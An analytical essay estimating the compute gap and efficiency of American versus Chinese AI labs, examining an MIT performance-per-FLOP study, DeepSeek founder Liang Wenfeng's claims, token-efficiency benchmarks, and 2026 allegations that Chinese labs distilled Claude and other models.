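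OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose comparable figures for their closed models. Analysts can't use the first method without a parameter count and a token count, or the second without the number of chips and the length of the run. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so compute is harder to estimate for the American side than for the Chinese one. An analyst can guess a closed model's size from how quickly it produces text, since smaller models run faster. Epoch AI suggests on this basis that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. But speed also depends on the chips and on how many users share them.

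Even a leaked parameter count would not be enough to work out the training compute of a 2026 model. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced R1-Zero, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, so the compute depends on how many attempts it makes and how long they are. For R1, everything after V3's run took only 5% of the total chip time. The share could be much larger for the latest American models, but no public figure exists. Epoch AI estimated o1's compute by assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training took relatively little compute.

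Analysts also cannot infer a model's training compute from its score. Models with similar scores can differ fivefold in training compute, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did. The inference also requires assuming a level of efficiency, which is what the analyst is trying to measure.

### From runs to budgets

Budgets are sometimes easier to find than the compute used in a single run. To list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses with audited accounts, so their spending is much easier to study than that of DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are private. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The gap with each company separately is even bigger, and would be more than twentyfold if the two had spent equal amounts. OpenAI outspent them by even more.

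Spending is only a rough guide to compute, though. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 33%, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A lab that pays $3 for the same hour gets a third less compute per dollar. Compute budgets also cover serving customers. Anthropic has many more customers than Zhipu or MiniMax, so the gap in compute for research and training is probably smaller than the gap in total spending.

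Epoch AI finds that Zhipu and MiniMax, like the American labs, spend most of their compute on experiments (tests, failed runs and smaller trials) rather than on the final training runs for released models. Comparing final runs can therefore give a different answer from comparing total compute budgets. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for its final run, while the follower has 10 and uses 4. The leader has ten times as much compute overall but uses only five times as much in its final run.

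The fivefold ratio belongs in the formula because C is the training compute behind a finished model. Using the tenfold ratio there would overstate the follower's efficiency by a factor of two. The tenfold ratio is a better guide to how many ideas each lab can test before it commits to a training run.

### How many chips does China have?

Lab budgets leave out a lot of Chinese compute, including that of large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so some analysts start from the country's total chip supply. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. They think smugglers brought in tens of thousands of more powerful Nvidia chips.

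These counts are a poor measure of computing power, because the chips are so different. Most of the million Nvidia GPUs were H800s and H20s. An H800 computes as fast as an H100. An H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and an H200 computes about as fast as an H100. So the million GPUs could have been equivalent to anything from about 160,000 to a million H100s, depending on the mix. Huawei's 200,000 chips were equivalent to about 76,000 H100s on paper, and fewer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature.

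Smuggling also looks more important when measured by computing power than by number of chips. If the legal deliveries were all H20s and smugglers brought in 50,000 H100s, the smuggled chips would make up 4% of the new chips in China but about 17% of the new computing power.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. If that is right, an analyst who counted only official imports and Chinese-made chips would miss about 45% of China's compute. The estimate can't be very precise, because smugglers hide what they do and rental contracts are private.

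Estimates of Huawei's production vary by a factor of two. McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for 2025, and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies, the main pieces of silicon in the chips, but that a shortage of advanced memory would limit it to 200,000–300,000 finished chips. Some of the dies in those chips may have been made outside China, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

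McGuire calculates that if Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025, their combined computing power would be less than 3% of what Nvidia produced that year. If Huawei made 800,000, double the highest public estimate, the share would be about 5%, and it would fall to 2% by 2027. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, but his conclusion that Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia doesn't depend on a low estimate of Huawei's production. However, these figures compare two manufacturers, and Chinese labs also use a great deal of Nvidia's output.

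Chinese-made chips have so far mattered less for training than one would expect from their numbers. Blablová and Rahman find that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference (running finished models for customers) and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei still contributes to training indirectly, since every Nvidia chip it replaces in inference becomes available for other work. Its role is likely to grow. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

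A national total is also weak evidence of what any one lab can do. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. That is around 3,000 times V3's training compute. But dozens of developers share the chips, a large part of them is used for inference, and Huawei's large clusters have historically had poor utilisation.

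### How big is the compute gap, and how much does an error matter?

The various comparisons give gaps of different sizes:

| What is compared | American advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 11× | The developers' own figures |
| Training compute of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 | about 10× | Epoch AI; the o1 figure is speculative |
| Compute spending in 2025, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined | over 10× | Epoch AI |
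| Investment in AI data centres by American and Chinese cloud companies | 7× | McGuire |
| Computing power of the chips made by Nvidia and Huawei in 2025 | 20× to over 30× | McGuire |

A reasonable guess is that a leading American lab uses ten times as much compute as a Chinese start-up. The gap between American labs and the largest Chinese technology companies may be smaller. The formula requires the ratio of training compute between the best American and Chinese models in 2026, which none of the rows gives. Llama 3.1 and V3 are both about two years old, and Llama 3.1 came from a company that was not clearly in the lead.

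Epoch AI's estimates of training compute over time suggest that the American advantage has grown, though not dramatically. Epoch warns that the models with the most compute aren't always the best ones, and that there is too little data on total compute budgets to see how they have changed. It guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same.

The evidence behind these figures varies a lot in quality. The best is a developer's disclosure that outsiders can check with two methods, as with V3. DeepSeek is the only source for V3's token count and chip-hours, but it would have had to falsify several figures consistently for the two methods to agree. Audited accounts are the next best evidence. They are reliable about money but don't show how much compute went into each model. Outside estimates of how many chips a company owns or makes are weaker, and those for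 Huawei differ by a factor of two. The share of China's compute that is smuggled or rented abroad is even harder to estimate, because the people involved have reasons to hide it. The training compute of closed American models is the least certain, because outsiders lack every input to both methods.

An error in either side's compute passes straight into the result. If the compute ratio is three times too high, the follower's efficiency comes out three times too high as well. In the worked example, with a seven-month lag and effective compute growing thirtyfold a year, a threefold error in either direction gives these results:

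| Case | True compute gap | Follower's efficiency | Months of lag from compute | Months of lag from know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 10× | 1.4× higher | 8.1 | −1.1 |
| The leader really used three times as much | 30× | 4.1× higher | 12.0 | −5.0 |
| The follower really used three times as much | 3.3× | 2.2× lower | 4.2 | +2.8 |

A threefold error in either side's compute estimate moves 3.9 months of lag from one cause to the other, more than half of the seven months to be explained. An error of that size is easy to make when the leader's figure is a guess about a closed model and the follower may rent chips abroad. If both figures are off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the inferred efficiency is off by a factor of nine, but errors in the same direction and by the same factor cancel. Analysts should therefore use the same method for both sides wherever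 possible, even if a more precise figure is available for one of them.

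## What do comparisons of performance per FLOP show?

The formula gives a follower's efficiency only indirectly, as what remains after accounting for the lag and the compute gap. Analysts can also look for it directly by comparing how well different labs' models perform for the compute that went into them. Researchers at MIT have done this for hundreds of models at once, others have compared pairs of similar models, and DeepSeek's founder has given his estimate of the efficiency gap.

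### The MIT study

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning methods of their own that get more performance out of the same compute. Their February 2026 study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they recorded the training compute, calculated with the rule of 6, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They then fitted this equation:

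logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Near 0% or 100%, even a large change in ability moves a score by only a few points, and using logits corrects for that. The 0.789 is how much the logit rises with ten times the compute, which would take a model's score from 50% to 69%.

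The period effect has one value for each of three release periods, so it captures methods that the whole field picked up. The developer effect, the "secret sauce", has one value for each developer. The model effect is whatever remains.

Any of these effects can be turned into a compute factor:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

OpenAI's developer effect, for example, is 0.805 relative to small developers. An effect of 0.789 is equivalent to using ten times the compute, so by this estimate a small developer would need 10^(0.805/0.789) = 10.5 times OpenAI's compute to get the same score in the same period.

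The study's estimate of 7.5× for shared progress compares the first period, which ended in September 2023, with the last, which began in July 2024. The effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so the regression places the whole gain before mid-2024. Shared progress is unlikely to have stopped then. The estimate may be noisy, or the later progress may have gone into reasoning models, which the study leaves out.

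The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. But models from the same developer also differ a lot. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

To find what drives the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After a correction for lucky guesses, the score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 on the logit scale. By their figures, training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, which alone would have raised the score by 2.9 on that scale. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because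 GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B. In their breakdown, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, hence their headline figure of 80–90%.

Know-how mattered more for small models. The compute needed for a score of about 15% fell fifty-fold in two years, and developers' own methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute.

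### How DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI compare

The study does not compare countries, but it estimates separate effects for ten developers, three of them Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and 01.AI, a start-up in Beijing. In the full sample, DeepSeek's compute factor is 2.3, Qwen's is 7.0, OpenAI's is 10.5 and 01.AI's is 22.8. By these factors, OpenAI is 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller samples, and the same calculation gives very different answers there:

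| Sample | OpenAI against DeepSeek | OpenAI against Qwen | OpenAI against 01.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 4.6× more efficient | 1.5× more efficient | 2.2× less efficient |
| 122 models from major developers | 1.9× more efficient | 1.3× less efficient | 4.8× less efficient |
| The 61 of those with the most compute | 4.2× more efficient | 24× more efficient | 7.4× more efficient |

OpenAI gets more performance per FLOP than DeepSeek in every row, by a factor equivalent to two to five months of lag if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Whether OpenAI leads Qwen and 01.AI depends on the sample. The developer effects hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues divided time into finer periods, so the results seem to depend much more on which models are included than on how time is divided.

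The results are so unstable because the standard errors are large. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 has a standard error of 0.692, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 2.16. In compute terms, OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. The true gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek could therefore be zero or favour DeepSeek.

OpenAI's interval is presumably so wide because its models used far more compute than those of the small developers that serve as the baseline. The slope of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.192, and any error in the slope adds up over every factor of ten in compute between two developers. Microsoft, which is best known for small models, has a standard error of only 0.086.

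### Errors in the compute figures

The regression also depends on some compute figures that are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and token counts of 16 closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates them. They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain, but used them to keep important frontier models in the data.

For GPT-4.5 the resulting figure is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times the largest figure that Epoch had published for any model by September 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of language models, gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, about a tenth as much. With the lower figure and the same slope, extra compute would explain 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, rather than all of it.

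Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, which left 793 models. The general pattern held, and compute still contributed most to progress at the frontier. With the closed models left out, DeepSeek-V3 was the best model of the last period.

V3's compute is probably wrong too. The rerun lists it as 10^25.8 FLOP, but the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 10^24.5. The rule of 6 gives the higher number when applied to all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, so the study seems to have counted them all, which inflates V3's compute 18-fold.

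With the error corrected, the rerun gives much less support to the claim that scale drives the frontier. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 73% for V3, a gain of 1.8 on the logit scale, and the rerun attributes 1.5 of that to extra compute. (The printed total is 2.5, which matches neither the two scores nor the sum of the parts.) But V3 actually used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would account for 0.5. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the improvement, and better methods the rest.

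If the main regression uses the same figure for V3, it also understates DeepSeek's efficiency. Correcting the figure would raise DeepSeek's overall factor by less than 18-fold, because V3 is only one of its models and the slope would also change. But a 4.6-fold increase would be enough to remove OpenAI's advantage in the full sample.

### What the sample leaves out

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before any of the leading American and Chinese models of 2026 came out, and nearly all of those are reasoning models.

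A fixed developer effect also averages over the whole two and a half years. If DeepSeek started out inefficient and improved quickly, the regression would estimate an efficiency somewhere in between, from which we could infer little about V3 and less about V4 Pro. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to estimate how the effects changed. They also had fewer than 809 independent training runs, since 770 of the models on their main source, a public leaderboard for open-weight models, came from 211 base models.

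The choice of benchmark probably makes compute look more important, because MMLU-Pro rewards factual knowledge and bigger models remember more facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that involve a lot of recall. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems, compute's share of frontier performance was 73–75%. Shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the gap between models from the same developer rose from 41× to 186×.

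The developer effect also reflects more than know-how, because it includes the benefit of distilling other models. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data to avoid a similar distortion.

### Why 80–90% is not compute's share of the lag

Even with perfect data, the 80–90% figure would not mean that chips cause 80–90% of the Chinese lag. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B with a model that, by the study's figures, used 5,000 times as much compute. The compute gap between American and Chinese labs is closer to tenfold, so it would account for a much smaller difference in performance.

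The study's other percentages have the same limitation. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to measure how much compute, period and developer each contribute to the differences in scores among models. This method adds the three factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. In the full sample, the three factors leave 47% of the variation unexplained, as differences between individual models.

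These shares depend on how much the models in the sample differ. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. If all the models had used the same amount, compute would have explained none of the variation, even though more compute would still have improved every model.

The regression can be used to split the performance gap between an American and a Chinese lab, though this takes a different calculation. A tenfold compute gap corresponds to 0.789 on the logit scale and OpenAI's 4.6-fold efficiency advantage over DeepSeek to 0.523, so compute would account for 60% of the performance difference between two such labs. The share is 78% with the 1.9-fold advantage from the major developers' sample and 42% with the 24-fold advantage over Qwen. In the sample where Qwen is more efficient than OpenAI, the share is 111%, because Qwen's better efficiency makes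 up for some of its compute shortage. The study is consistent with all four estimates.

### R1 against o1

Comparing two models of similar ability avoids the regression, but the result then depends on which two are chosen. The best-known pair is DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. By Epoch AI's partly speculative estimates, o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. R1 was close behind o1 on at least some benchmarks, so DeepSeek appears to be almost ten times as efficient as OpenAI.

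By those estimates, nearly all of the compute went into the starting models, V3 for R1 and GPT-4o for o1, so the tenfold ratio mostly compares V3 with GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before V3. If efficiency grows six- to tenfold a year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4o in December with 2.8 to 3.8 times less compute, which leaves DeepSeek with an advantage of 2.6 to 3.5 times. GPT-4o also learned from images and audio, while V3 learned only from text, so some of GPT-4o's compute presumably went to abilities that R1 doesn't have. If Epoch AI's guess for o1 is three times too high, the remaining advantage disappears.

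Other pairs of models give different results. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compares V3 with GPT-4.5, which used 115 times as much compute by its figures, and attributes the difference to V3's architecture. But GPT-4.5 is the better model, and its lead on MMLU-Pro is equivalent to using about 7.7 times the compute, based on the MIT slope. V3 would therefore be 15 times as efficient, rather than 115. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were also inefficient for their size, and guesses the same about Doubao Pro, a model from ByteDance. Choosing Grok 3 as the American model would therefore make the Chinese lab look more efficient, while choosing Doubao Pro as the Chinese model would make it look less so. Because efficiency can vary 41-fold within a single developer, one pair of models is weak evidence about two labs and even weaker evidence about two countries.

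### Liang Wenfeng's estimates

In July 2024, five months before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his own estimate in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the best Chinese labs might need twice the compute of the best foreign ones because their model structure and training dynamics were weaker, and might need to double it again because they got less out of their data. Together, that would be four times the compute for the same result.

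If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a fourfold shortfall in efficiency would cause a lag of about five months. Adding a tenfold shortage of compute brings the expected lag to 13 months. Epoch measured a lag of 14 months in May 2024, which fits Liang's estimate fairly well, although the tenfold compute gap is a later figure and effective compute may have been growing more slowly at the time.

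Liang knew the results of DeepSeek's experiments but had no access to OpenAI's, so his comparison was an informed guess. He was also describing Chinese labs at a time when most of them, according to his interviewer, copied Meta's Llama design. Liang thought that design was two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and in the cost of running the model. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap, and the V3 and R1 figures suggest that it closed much of it within months.

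By July 2026 Liang apparently blamed DeepSeek's lag entirely on a lack of compute. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. According to the minutes, he also said that differences in talent and model capabilities all came down to compute.

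Those numbers don't quite support his conclusion. At thirtyfold growth a year, a twentyfold compute gap produces a lag of under 11 months. A lag of 12 to 18 months would mean DeepSeek was also 1.5 to 8 times less efficient. Compute alone would explain a lag that long only if efficiency grew between 1.5-fold and fourfold a year, which is at the low end of the published estimates. But Epoch's scores put V4 Pro only 6.5 months behind at its release, which would make DeepSeek about three times more efficient than the leaders.

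The minutes are also weak evidence. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them when Zhang wrote, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. If the comments are genuine, he made them while raising money. A shortage of chips is a more attractive explanation to give investors than a shortage of skill, because they can help fix a chip shortage.

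A circulated transcript of the same meeting, also unconfirmed, gives a different reason for part of the gap. In extracts published in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says DeepSeek trails in post-training mainly because it has less high-quality annotated data, meaning examples that skilled people have written or marked. He says half of its core researchers were working on annotation. In one answer he says DeepSeek can't afford as much annotation as American labs, and in another that the limit is time rather than money or chips, because the American labs started earlier. Either way, the shortage would lower DeepSeek's measured efficiency, as the twofold data gap did in his 2024 estimate, and more GPUs would not directly fix it.

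### Model size and tokens per answer

According to Zhang, Liang also put the largest American models at roughly 800 billion active parameters and China's most advanced at tens of billions, which he called a tenfold gap. He added that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. By the rule of 6, a tenfold gap in size and a twentyfold gap in training compute would mean that the American models were trained on about twice as many tokens.

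A smaller model that matches a larger one's score might reflect better know-how, but it might also be using more tokens per answer. Reasoning models can raise their scores this way, so training compute is only part of the compute behind a score. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and tokens per answer on a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 scored 41.5% on its low setting, with about 5,000 tokens per answer, and 66% on its high setting, with about 19,500. Both settings used the same model, so the training compute was the same.

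Du and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs 5.1 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for similar accuracy, and treat this as a sign of a large efficiency gap between open-weight and closed models. Their full results are less one-sided:

| Chinese model | American model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Chinese tokens relative to American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 (low) | 43.5% and 41.5% | 25,492 and 5,003 | 5.1× |
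| DeepSeek-V3.2 | o4-mini (high) | 43.5% and 43.5% | 25,492 and 25,677 | 1.0× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% and 41.0% | 25,492 and 30,622 | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 mini (high) | 52.5% and 52.0% | 41,746 and 29,297 | 1.4× |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | o3-mini (high) | 38.5% and 37.0% | 28,558 and 21,623 | 1.3× |

The fivefold gap appears only against the newest OpenAI model. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses about as many tokens as o4-mini, which OpenAI released seven and a half months earlier, so in this comparison DeepSeek trails in token efficiency by about as much as Chinese labs usually trail in capability. Du and colleagues also chose the problems on which the models' outputs differed most in length, which exaggerates the typical gap.

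Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern among models from mid-2025. Open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple questions such as what the capital of Australia is. The test had only a handful of questions of each kind, and the tenfold figure comes from the French company Mistral. On one school-level problem, a version of R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b used 268. R1 wrote in full sentences and repeatedly checked its work, while gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped notes.

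That difference may reflect priorities more than ability. Nous Research found that closed models had become terser with each version, which cuts the cost of serving customers. It also found that DeepSeek's and Qwen's models had become wordier, possibly because their developers cared more about scores. A lab that wanted shorter answers could train for them, and anyone can study the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b.

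Token counts are also a poor measure of compute, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. V3.2 uses 5.1 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 but, like V3, has only 37 billion active parameters, so it does as much arithmetic per answer as a model with 189 billion active parameters would with GPT-5.2's token count. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.2's size, but if it is larger than that, V3.2 uses less compute per answer.

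Chinese labs have also worked on making each token cheaper. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, as saying that the labs found ways to cut the calculations in attention by an order of magnitude because they had less compute. It also quotes Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin, who says that models such as GLM-5.2 do "reasonably well" on about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. Part of that difference may be efficiency, but prices include the developer's profit margin and American models still do better on the hardest tasks, so the cost figure can't be converted into performance per FLOP.

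## Does high efficiency prove that a follower has the know-how?

A good score from little compute, which the comparisons so far treat as a sign of skill, can also come from distilling a stronger model or tuning to the published tests. Distillation gives a follower the benefit of compute it never used itself, and tuning to the tests raises its model's scores more than its ability. Both raise A in the formula, so an analyst who doesn't correct for them will count them as know-how.

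### How the teacher's compute goes missing

RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* explains that distillation, in the original, technical sense, trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Outsiders can't see all of those probabilities for a closed model such as Claude, so labs that distil a closed model train on the text it writes.

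That text saves compute because learning to reason from scratch takes a lot of it. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem has almost nothing to learn from. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model quickly gets it to the point where it can solve some problems.

Suppose a lab working alone would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score. A follower with identical methods trains a model of 32 billion parameters with only 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains it on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, which is roughly what Epoch AI says it takes to distil R1. By the rule of 6, the second step costs 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose the follower then gets the same score:

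| | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training on the teacher's answers | none | 0.0008 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apparent efficiency | 1 | 4 |

The follower looks four times as efficient, although its methods are the same.

Adding the teacher's compute to the follower's would overcorrect. If the teacher took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the follower's total would be 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the follower would look ten times less efficient than the lab that worked alone. The right figure is the compute the follower would have needed without a teacher, which nobody can observe.

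The earlier worked example had a tenfold compute gap, a seven-month lag and thirtyfold growth, and the follower came out 1.4 times more efficient than the leader. Distillation could account for that and more:

| Compute saved by distillation | Efficiency of the follower's own methods | Months of lag from compute | Months of lag from know-how | Months of lag removed by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
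| None | 1.4× higher | 8.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2× | 1.5× lower | 8.1 | +1.3 | 2.4 |
| 4× | 2.9× lower | 8.1 | +3.8 | 4.9 |
| 8× | 5.8× lower | 8.1 | +6.2 | 7.3 |

Any saving above 1.4× turns the follower's advantage in know-how into a shortfall.

The table assumes that the leader makes no similar savings, which may be wrong. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, suspects that Western labs also train on text from their own earlier models. The formula should include only the difference between the two sides' savings.

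### How big is the saving?

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Epoch AI compares four of them with their teacher on AIME and MATH, which are both competition mathematics, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
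| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student has about a fifth of R1's active parameters. It gets 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of R1's scores on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

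The amount of compute that distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, but for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. An analyst who used only MATH could credit a distilling lab with a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its makers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. From these examples, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation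 can reduce the compute needed by several times but not by ten times. The Olmo 3 comparison is in tokens and the GPT-5 comparison is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into FLOP.

A several-fold saving would still leave a lab with a lot of work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a teacher model's answers mostly help at the start of post-training, when labs use about a million problems with good solutions to seed the behaviour they want. A lab then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning to reach a model like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

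Beren similarly argues that in reinforcement learning, another model's answers are a poor substitute for the model's own attempts. He says the hard parts are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and that each lab has to work these out for itself. He cites R1-Zero as proof that a lab can do without a teacher model, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, so he knows the practice first-hand but also has a reason to defend it.

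Published recipes support both of them. According to Lambert, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with three successive rounds of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks and finally for general use. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on text and images together for Kimi K2.5. A lab that can do this has considerable know-how, even if a teacher's answers gave it a head start.

### What the accusations of 2026 establish

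American companies and officials accused Chinese labs of distillation throughout 2026. In a 12 February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three labs. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

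The White House made its own accusation in April, and in July accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

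Anthropic's own September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger counts than in February:

| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
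| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. The labs' counts cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the labs. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

These figures are allegations. They come from Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence. That must be difficult, because students, academics and ordinary developers in China use the same unofficial resellers to reach Claude, according to Lawfare. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless".

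Moonshot has also denied that distillation explains K3. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The same article cites an unnamed person who says Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has become harder to get. Moonshot's account and Anthropic's could both be true, since Moonshot could have both improved its architecture and distilled Claude.

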